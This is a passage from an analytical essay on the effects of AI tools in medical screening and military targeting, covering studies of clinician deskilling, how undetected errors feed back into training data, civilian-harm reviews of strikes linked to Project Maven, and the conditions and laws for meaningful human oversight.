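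Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials did worse than usual when the AI was off. A much larger American study makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI raised detection at 42 facilities that had the device relative to 97 control facilities, whose doctors presumably had no regular exposure to it.

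Even if AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, they may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less focused and less motivated without AI, and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor could probably recover from a bad habit faster than from a lost skill, but patients examined in the meantime would be no better off than if the skill had been lost.

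### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

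| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis took account of who did each examination, their odds of finding a polyp after AI were almost the same as before it. Their unadjusted rate was higher after AI than before, but three doctors with low or middling rates did very few examinations in that phase. The study can't rule out a moderate loss for the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

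Pedersen and colleagues tested Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between aided and unaided work. The Norwegian researchers suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Their study also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could easily have missed a loss like the one in Poland if that loss was mainly in small growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed in Poland. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also gained well over a year of ordinary practice during the study, which may have hidden some harm.

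*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital in Japan for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas became better at finding them unaided, while the others showed no significant change. The good detectors may have learned from the software's marks, but they might also have improved over three years without it.

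Critics of the Japanese study noticed that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. This explanation is plausible, but such differences could also have affected the study's main result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is, which seems right.

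### "Intuition rust"

Doctors and their colleagues may notice a change in themselves before it affects any measured result. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. The participants were 42 staff of a North American hospital system: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who work out the dose) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud while working.

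Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after some months a senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", because he sensed less often that something was wrong with a plan. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without AI. In an informal exercise, a few people took longer to make a plan from scratch than they used to.

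This is good evidence of how the work changed and how people felt about it, but weak evidence of how much skill they lost. Ehsan and colleagues did not test everyone's unaided planning at the start and end of the year, and had no comparison group without AI. Making fewer candidate plans could also be sensible if the software's first plan is usually good. During the year, the researchers added a display of how colleagues had handled earlier AI plans and why. Participants said the display helped them resist following the software blindly, so the study doesn't isolate the effects of the planning software.

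Some staff had already invented remedies. One person made at least one plan a week without AI, and one team bet a coffee each week on what the software would propose. Ehsan and colleagues worked with the participants to turn such ideas into a framework. The software would flag instant approvals, a colleague would then review the case with the AI off, and staff would spend some of the saved time on manual practice. The hospital would also keep a list of tasks never to automate.

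The researchers assessed the framework in two workshops, one with seven hospital staff and one with ten people from software development. Both groups applied it to imagined situations. Nobody has yet measured whether it preserves skill. An alert for instant approvals could also mislead, because an expert may need only seconds for an easy case, and a careless reviewer could wait longer before clicking.

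### Novices who learn from AI

AI can also help people learn. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 master's students with no radiology experience attended a lecture and a 25-minute training session on ten cases. They then practised on 30 chest scans, half of which showed cancer, by judging whether the lump in each scan was cancer. The researchers randomly assigned students to have AI in the training session, in the practice, in both or in neither. The AI outlined the lump, described its features and gave a probability of cancer.

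| AI help | Accuracy of one student | Sensitivity compared with no AI | Accuracy of three students | Accuracy of three if errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | – | 70% | 76% |
| Training only | 71% | 5 points lower | 73% | 80% |
| Practice only | 75% | 9 points lower | 83% | 85% |
| Both | 81% | 5 points higher | 89% | 91% |

Students who had AI only in training were more accurate when they later worked unaided because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers. Students who had AI only in practice also missed more cancers. Only students who had AI in both phases became more accurate and also found more cancers. This group's gain in sensitivity and the loss after AI in training alone are both statistically uncertain. One reason for the better results with AI in both phases is that students who had trained with the AI rejected its correct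 answers less often (16% against 23%), while being about as likely as the others to reject its wrong answers. The AI alone still got 83% of the 30 scans right, slightly more than the best group of students.

The second experiment tested more directly what students retained once the AI was removed. All 240 diagnosed the last 15 scans without help. Those who had used AI on the first 15 scans got 88% right, compared with 78% for those who had never had it. Students who had seen only the AI's outlines and probabilities during training got 82% right.

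These students had no skill to lose, and the researchers tested them soon after the AI's help ended. The results therefore don't conflict with the Polish study, and they don't show how a career of working with AI would affect skill. He and colleagues also don't mention any other feedback for the students who practised without AI. A teacher who revealed the biopsy result after each scan might have taught them just as much, without the AI's mistakes.

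The last two columns of the table show how much students' errors overlapped. He and colleagues simulated committees in which two students gave a diagnosis and a third settled any disagreement. Without AI, a committee did 6 percentage points worse than it would have if its members' errors were unrelated. The gap was 7 points when students had AI only in training, and 2 points when they had it in practice. The difference between 6 and 7 is too small to show that students had learned the same mistakes from the AI. The researchers report high statistical significance for such differences, but they calculated it from 5,000 simulated draws from the same students.

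The students shared fewer errors when they saw the same AI because it corrected many mistakes they would otherwise have made in common, and they rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers. If three people each independently follow a wrong answer a third of the time, a majority follows it in 26% of cases. If each follows it 80% of the time, roughly as the inexperienced radiologists did in the simulated mammography experiment, a majority follows it in 90% of cases, and a second opinion adds very little. Hospitals whose staff trust the same model that much can't assume that staff errors will overlap as little as the students' did.

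People and models could also influence each other in a cycle. A model learns from labels people have written, trainees learn from the model, and some of those trainees later write the labels for the next model. A mistake could persist through every stage unless biopsies or other independent evidence corrected it.

### When targeting software is jammed, deceived or withdrawn

Everything this section says about armed forces is inferred from these medical studies. Analysts who mostly confirm or reject the software's labels would get little practice in searching video themselves. If the military also needs fewer analysts, fewer juniors would gain the experience that a senior reviewer needs. Soldiers change posts often, so after some years a unit may have nobody who ever did the work without software, even if no individual has lost any skill.

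If an enemy jams the software's data links, the staff know they have to work without it, but there may be too few of them. Suppose the disputed claim about Maven is true, and 20 people with the software can do the work of 2,000 without it. If those 20 lost the software, they could do only 1% of that work, even if they were as skilled as their predecessors.

Deception is worse in one respect, because the screen looks normal. An enemy who knows what the model fails to recognise can disguise launchers to exploit it, and only an analyst who can still identify a launcher unaided is likely to notice. Medicine has no real equivalent, because tumours don't adapt to the software used to detect them.

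Users usually get some warning before an AI system is withdrawn. American federal agencies, for example, had six months to stop using Claude. That may be enough time to retrain people who once had the skill, but it is hardly enough for people who never had it to become experienced analysts.

A loss of skill would also be harder to notice in an army than in a hospital. The Polish researchers could compare detection rates because adenomas are about equally common from one season to the next in similar patients. If analysts working without software find fewer launchers, they may have become less skilled, or the enemy may have moved the launchers.

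### Unaided practice and known answers

Not every skill is worth preserving, but an organisation should keep those it needs to check its AI or to replace it when it fails. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says some people will not care about deskilling if doctors with AI find more cancers. But an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A hospital that can postpone screening for a week during a breakdown needs less capacity to work without AI than an army under attack.

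Regular unaided work is the obvious remedy, but it is unclear how much people need. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If they really lost skill, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it, and one manual plan a week would be unlikely to do so. The Japanese doctors also alternated and showed no decline, so the two studies don't establish whether doing half the work unaided is enough or far more than needed.

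Unaided work on real patients can also reduce the number of cancers found. If a screening programme turned off AI for 5% of 100,000 women, and the difference found in the Swedish MASAI trial held, it would find about seven fewer cancers at screening. Radiologists could avoid this by practising on old mammograms instead. At the reading speeds recorded in Germany, reading 100 mammograms would take less than two hours. Radiologists should learn the biopsy result after each one, because practice without correct answers may only make them more confident in their mistakes.

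Old cases with known answers can also be used to test people, but they measure one person's skill poorly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a radiologist's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a clinic would need about 290 cancers in each of two tests. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year sees about 60 cancers. If 20 radiologists each read 15 cancers per test, the results would be enough to detect such a fall in the group, but not to identify who needed more practice.

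The clinic needs to test staff with and without the software. Cases with the AI off show whether staff could manage during a breakdown, and cases where the AI is wrong show whether they can still correct it. Like the earlier experiments, such a test contains too many cancers to show how well staff notice cancers when they are rare.

An army can test its analysts by hiding its own vehicles during an exercise, so that it knows the right answers. It can switch off the software halfway through, or have its engineers build decoys that fool the model, and count the vehicles the analysts find. The decoys would show whether the analysts could cope with tricks the engineers had thought of, but an enemy may think of others.

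## How errors come to light

In ordinary work, unlike in an exercise where an army hides its own vehicles, nobody knows the right answers in advance. People can correct a wrong prediction only if someone later discovers the error and tells those who made the prediction or those who build the next model.

### Forty-eight out of forty-eight

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the readers recalled 197, of whom 48 had cancer, and passed 9,803, of whom 12 had cancer. Only the recalled women had further tests. If the programme never followed up the others, its records would contain only the 48 cancers the readers found, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100% instead of 80%.

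Statisticians call this partial verification because only some cases, usually the flagged ones, get the definitive test. It distorts specificity too. Of the 197 women with a definite answer, 149 had no cancer, and the readers had flagged all of them. A researcher who used only these 197 women would calculate a specificity of 0%. The share of flagged women who had cancer, 48 in 197, is still correct. Staff can therefore calculate how often a programme's flags are right, but not how many cancers it misses.

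Partial verification can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model flags the same 197 women plus ten of the 12 whose cancers the readers missed. A clinic that counts every woman without a biopsy as healthy will record those ten as false alarms, although the model has cut missed cancers from 12 to two.

With follow-up, the 12 missed cancers appear as interval cancers. Assuming for simplicity that all of them cause symptoms within two years, the programme learns its true sensitivity two years after the screen. It could try to find out sooner by giving MRI scans to a random sample of the women it cleared. But only about one in 800 of these women has cancer, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 30% chance of including none with cancer.

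### Misses that become training data

If nobody discovers a missed cancer, the mammogram stays in the archive labeled as normal. If developers train the next model on that archive, they will be using the 12 cancers as examples of healthy breasts.

Suppose most of the 12 had the same faint distortion in the tissue. The next model learns to give such distortions low scores. Radiologists who see the low scores recall fewer of these women, so fewer biopsy results for this kind of cancer reach the archive. The evidence that could correct the model shrinks with each version. If the programme doesn't follow women up, its records look as good as before.

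Developers can avoid much of this by waiting until follow-up is complete and relabelling the scans of women who turned out to have cancer. They can also have radiologists read some scans without seeing a score, so that not every label depends on the previous model. But waiting means the newest scans in the training data are at least two years old, and the clinic may have bought new X-ray machines since then.

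### When the scanners or the women change

A model's accuracy can drift when its images or patients stop resembling those engineers tuned it on. Some drift is easy to detect without knowing who has cancer, such as when a new scanner raises all the scores. A model that normally flags 10% of scans should flag about 1,000 of the next 10,000, give or take 60, so 1,200 flags would be a clear warning.

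A gradual loss of cancers is harder to detect. Suppose the programme in the example starts to miss six more cancers per 10,000 women. Its recalls fall from 197 to 191 and its confirmed cancers from 48 to 42, both well within the range of chance. Interval cancers rise from 12 to 18, which could also be chance, and the rise takes two years to appear. A programme that pools data on 100,000 women would have about 180 interval cancers instead of 120, a rise very unlikely to be due to chance.

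A change in the population can also look like a loss of accuracy. If the programme starts inviting younger women and the base rate falls to 0.3%, the same error rates yield 24 detected cancers and about 150 false alarms. One in seven recalled women then has cancer, instead of one in four. Younger women also tend to have denser breasts, which hide tumours, so sensitivity may fall too.

### How screening programmes audit themselves

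In *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, Milch and Lee (2025) describe the aims of AI in mammography as better detection, fewer recalls and smoother workflow. A clinic can measure recalls and workload within weeks, but it needs years of follow-up to know how many cancers it missed.

Organised programmes find out which screened women later developed cancer by matching their lists against a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from many hospitals. Radiologists then look again at the earlier mammogram of each woman with an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next was due. Some of these images show nothing even in hindsight, some show a faint sign, and some show a tumour that the reader should have caught. A tumour is easier to see for someone who knows it is there, so a fair review mixes these scans with normal ones and doesn't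 reveal which are which. The original readers can then learn from their misses.

In such an audit, a radiologist can't reread a scan exactly as she would have two years ago, but a clinic that keeps the old version of a model can run it on the same scan and compare its result with the new version's. The clinic has to store the images and record which version and threshold it used for each woman. It should also record whether the radiologist saw the model's score, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether she missed the cancer on her own or followed the model.

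The answers remain imprecise even with registries. The MASAI trial included nearly 106,000 women but could not establish whether AI-supported reading changes the rate of interval cancers.

### After a strike

In targeting, even the flagged cases often get no definitive test.

| | What a screening programme learns | What an armed force may learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True case, flagged | A biopsy confirms the cancer | Wreckage, intercepted calls or captured documents may confirm the target |
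| Non-case, flagged | Further tests find no cancer | Relatives or reporters may come forward, and the force may dispute their account |
| True case, not flagged | The cancer appears later | The enemy attacks, or nothing happens |
| Non-case, not flagged | The woman stays well | Usually nothing, because nobody checks |

Damage assessment usually starts with pictures from the air. Analysts estimate the physical damage, whether the target can still function, and what its loss means for the enemy. They can do all of this without learning who was in the building. The explosion may have destroyed the documents, phones and bodies that would have identified the occupants, and the attacking force may not control the ground.

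The enemy can make a strike look more successful or more harmful than it was. A burnt decoy may look like a destroyed launcher, and an armed group can invent civilian deaths. In March 2019, the US Defense Department accused the Somali Islamist group al-Shabaab of inventing such deaths (The Washington Times, 2019). The accusation may be true in some cases, which makes it harder for families with true reports to be heard.

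If nobody establishes who the dead were, the prediction that led to the strike can become the official record. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 men, of whom 900 are fighters, and counts every one as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise. If relatives and reporters can prove it for five of the 100 civilians, the army's records will show that it was right 99.5% of the time. Developers who trained a model on those records would give it 95 civilians labelled as fighters.

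American practice has reportedly come close to such a rule. TRT World's *When official narratives on drone strikes become the sole reported truth*, an opinion piece, cites a 2012 New York Times report that the US government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants until someone proved otherwise. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a targeting model on such labels.

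A strike near El Buur, in central Somalia, shows how such a record can form. On 2 April 2018 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that the previous day's strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. According to The Intercept (2019), the five included a woman and a child. In March 2019 AFRICOM still said that none of its air strikes had harmed a civilian. It admitted the two deaths in April 2019, after its commander had ordered a review. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019) attributes the review to the recent increase in strikes and to interest from Amnesty International and Congress.

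The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that an internal inquiry concluded that those involved had followed standard procedures, and suggested that the victims' identities might never be known. In The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*, a reporter describes meeting the family in Mogadishu, where they were still waiting to hear from the Pentagon. An inquiry limited to whether staff followed the procedures can't show whether the procedures work. No public information links this strike to AI, although Maven had reached Somalia by then.

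### Which deaths a review accepts

The US military accepts responsibility for civilian harm if the evidence shows that the harm more likely than not occurred, a standard known as preponderance of the evidence. Missing evidence therefore counts against the victims, although before an attack, doubt about whether a person is a civilian is supposed to count in that person's favour.

AFRICOM applied this standard to a case near the Somali town of Jamaame. The Guardian (2026) drew on photographs, video, X-rays of shrapnel wounds and witness accounts, and found that a US strike in November 2025 had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November, but said the available information did not meet the standard. It did not say whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not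 link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also counted 12 civilian deaths there, but its count covered the following three days and included deaths from both air strikes and ground fighting, so it doesn't show who killed whom.

AFRICOM has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, whereas Airwars, a British group that monitors harm from air strikes, estimates up to 170 in 103 incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset compiled from Airwars' Somali records, lists the sources as news media, military statements, human-rights groups, information requests and Somali Twitter. These sources can repeat each other's mistakes and may all miss deaths in a remote village. *Appendix A* also counts 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which AFRICOM had claimed only 245.

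AFRICOM has defended its lower figures by citing intelligence methods "not available to non-military organizations" (quoted in Defense One, 2019). It may know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check whether that explains the gap.

Yemen is a more encouraging case. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025, which Congress requires. The Pentagon accepted that three incidents in Yemen had killed 153 people: 80 at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five in Sanaa. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military. Its own count for the seven-week campaign was at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon therefore accepted about a tenth as many incidents as Airwars counted, but about two-thirds as many deaths. A strike that kills two people in a car may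 leave little evidence and is easier to overlook than the bombing of a port that kills dozens of workers.

The United States is one of very few countries that publish such a report, but it has become less open about Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

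### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of whether Maven's arrival changed the harm to civilians in Somalia. The analysis relies on a claim in Manson's book that the software reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that month with the two years after. The figures here come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

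| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

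Maven was supposed to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to increase if it worked as intended. But Shabibi names other causes for the increase. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more extensively.

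Some of the harm under the looser rules came before Maven. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty International links those rules to a strike that killed three civilian men on 12 November 2017. The software arrived weeks later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that AFRICOM attributed the faster pace to its Somali partners becoming better at gathering information in raids and using it to find more targets.

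The counts may not be comparable over time. Amnesty was investigating strikes in Somalia by 2018, and monitors may have found a larger share of civilian deaths because more people were looking for them. Monitors also disagree. New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) found no reports of civilian casualties in the first 50 strikes of 2019. The numbers are also so small that the date dividing the two periods matters. Defense One mentions a strike at Illimey in early December 2017 that allegedly killed five civilians and for which AFRICOM released no record. Moving the dividing date by a few days could shift such a case from one period to the other.

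The biggest obstacle is that the Pentagon hasn't disclosed which strikes used Maven. If it used the software in only 15 of the 153 later strikes, and those strikes killed twice as many civilians as the others, average civilian deaths per strike would rise by only about 10%, which ordinary variation would hide. If it used Maven in every strike, no one could separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. The Intercept's article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI from the available cases.

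The analysis weakens the claim that AI made American strikes in Somalia much safer. If it had, deaths per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed them up, and they didn't fall. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the response that Bot Mutiny quotes includes no figures for Somalia. According to Manson, early versions of Maven had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

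Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. That helps developers who want to try out unreliable software, but if mistakes have few consequences for the military, nobody may investigate them, and the developers then learn less from the trial.

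### The vehicle in Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was heading home from work at an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

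The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when Manson's book appeared.

If the account is right, the model may have made no error. It found a vehicle that human observers had missed, and an engineer scoring the software on vehicle detection would record a success. The commander then had to decide whether the people in the vehicle were a threat, and the public account doesn't explain how he decided or how much time he had. If the men were labourers, the fatal mistake was in that judgement, and Maven contributed by showing him the vehicle in the middle of a raid.

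No one has proven that Maven labelled the vehicle as hostile, or that the crew would otherwise have let it pass. The US military has not accepted that the men were civilians. A review that recorded what the software displayed and what the commander saw for himself could answer most of these questions.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview carried by WBOI, gives a slightly different count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

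The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump said without evidence that Iran had done it. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the US responsible. The preliminary findings, from early March, attributed the strike to outdated targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. The Pentagon had not published its full report by mid-October, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. The account below therefore relies on officials who spoke to reporters.

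Bloomberg reported in September that investigators examining the attack on an Iranian primary school had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) relays the details from American media in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The US had listed the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

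The error had come to light nearly seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people who needed it. The label may have been right when someone entered it, but it wasn't updated when the building's use changed, which is a kind of drift in a single record.

AI's reported role is narrower than some headlines suggest. According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the software, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff expected a check that the company says it had not agreed to provide, and they may have made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance.

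*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the same investigation and lists staffing cuts among the causes, but its headline claims more than the investigation found. None of these reports establishes that a model classified the school as military, put it on the target list or moved it up the ranking. Nor do they establish whether Claude, which was reportedly part of Maven at the time, played any role.

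People working without Maven might also have missed the mistake. Outdated records caused such errors long before this software existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US said that analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency and that its databases didn't show the embassy's current location. But an analyst who had spent ten minutes with a recent picture of the Minab site might well have noticed a football pitch. To find out whether AI made the strike more likely, investigators would need to know who looked at the file, for how long, and what the screen showed about the age of the data.

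### What a study of military AI would need

In a May 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky argues that theory can't settle whether military AI helps or harms civilians. It might help armies distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, or it might produce large numbers of wrong targets that people approve without proper scrutiny. Because both are plausible, he calls for rigorous research into how such systems affect decisions in war, including what makes people rely on them more or less. One question he leaves open is whether armies in intense urban wars would destroy less without these systems or would still attack as widely as their staff could manage.

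Shereshevsky doesn't set out a detailed study design, but answering his question requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the software. That isn't possible when the software is introduced on a single date, as in Somalia. An armed force could instead give it to similar units at different times, under the same strike rules, and compare the units that have it with those still waiting. The large American study of colonoscopy similarly compared facilities with and without AI. Even this comparison could mislead, because units at war are less alike than clinics and commanders would want to give the software first to units in the heaviest fighting.

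Researchers would also need a record of each strike showing the model's version, what it displayed, who reviewed the output and what that person had concluded before seeing it. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that understanding a model's outputs in light of its training data is key to recognising patterns of civilian harm. If a model trained in one region repeatedly mistakes water tankers in another for fuel trucks, investigators who examine each strike separately may attribute each error to bad luck.

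A public statement that the military used AI does not show what went wrong in a strike. US Central Command announced that Maven had helped to find targets for its strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that months later the military accepted it was "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. The two may have been near a correctly identified target, or the target may have been misidentified. A better recognition model would help only in the second case.

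The people who establish what a strike hit should not know whether AI was involved, and they should examine some strikes that nobody has complained about. If they examined only strikes that drew complaints, the study would repeat the problem of partial verification, with complaints instead of recalls determining which cases get a closer look. The study would also need a sample of rejected nominations to check whether reviewers turned down real targets. Armed forces have good reason to keep much of this secret, since an enemy who learned which vehicles a model overlooks would use them. They could still let researchers with security clearance analyse the records and publish only the rates.

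Shereshevsky's larger concern is the number of targets, which error rates alone would not address. In his illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second were mistakes, and the army attacked every target, it would make 10 wrongful attacks a year using people's targets and about 180 using the more accurate system's. The correct attacks could also kill bystanders without breaking the law, and an audit of wrong predictions would not count those deaths. A study would have to count everyone killed, including in strikes the army considers correct.

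## What human oversight requires and who answers for errors

An audit finds errors only after they have done harm, so preventing harm often depends on the person at the screen. Human oversight means that a person can actually understand, check, override or stop a system's output. A signature on a file doesn't show that the signer could do this.

### Conditions for overseeing a prediction

To oversee a prediction, a person needs time to examine it, information from outside the system that made it, the competence to judge what she sees, the authority to reject the prediction, and no reason to fear doing so. The table applies these conditions to a radiologist reviewing a flagged mammogram and an officer reviewing a truck that software has labelled a missile launcher.

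| Condition | Radiologist | Targeting officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | About a minute, and longer for a doubtful scan | Minutes or hours, depending on the queue and on whether the truck may drive away |
| Independent information | The image, earlier images and, after recall, further tests | The video and other reports, if she can open them and they have separate origins |
| Competence | Has read thousands of scans and learned some biopsy results | Has trained in exercises but rarely learns who was in a vehicle |
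| Authority to refuse | Can pass the scan, subject to the procedure for disagreements | Can return the file, but a superior may overrule her |
| No penalty for refusing | May face a lawsuit if the woman has cancer | May get the blame if the launcher escapes and kills soldiers |

Extra time does not help reviewers catch errors if they have no independent information. In the case of the school in Minab, an officer with a whole afternoon but only the outdated record could have found nothing wrong with the file.

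A weakness in one condition also limits the benefit of the others. Suppose a day's queue contains ten wrong nominations and the officer has time to examine five of them properly. For three of those five, she can open a record that reveals the mistake. She refuses two but approves the third because her superior wants the strike. Her review has stopped two of the ten wrong strikes, and doubling her time would stop only two more if nothing else changed.

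Paperwork alone can penalize an officer for refusing to approve a file. If approval takes one click and refusal takes 20 minutes of paperwork, an officer who correctly refuses five files spends 100 minutes on forms. If she has 250 files to review in a 12-hour shift, she could have reviewed about 35 others in that time.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives a similar list for people who decide on attacks: training, information, time and procedures. It doesn't include protection for those who refuse.

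### Article 14 and the rules for medical devices

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and most diagnostic software counts as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

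Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. But the chest X-ray experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that it would be hard to prove that automation bias had caused a particular error.

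The Act doesn't require a person to decide every case. Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a match in certain uses of remote biometric identification, but it has no such rule for mammograms. It therefore seems to allow a model to clear low-scoring scans on its own, as long as somebody can monitor and stop it.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028, and set a date of 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses such as recruitment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A program already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so developers and regulators may argue about which updates count. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical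 devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14, on human oversight, would no longer bind their makers directly.

Until 2028, European clinics depend mainly on the Medical Device Regulation. An independent body must assess most diagnostic software before its maker can sell it, and the maker must keep collecting evidence afterwards. Approval covers a stated purpose, so a clinic that buys a program as an aid to radiologists but lets it dismiss scans alone is using it for something the assessors may never have examined.

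In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most such programs by comparing them with devices already on the market. It can also approve a plan for future updates, so the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if a radiologist can easily check it.

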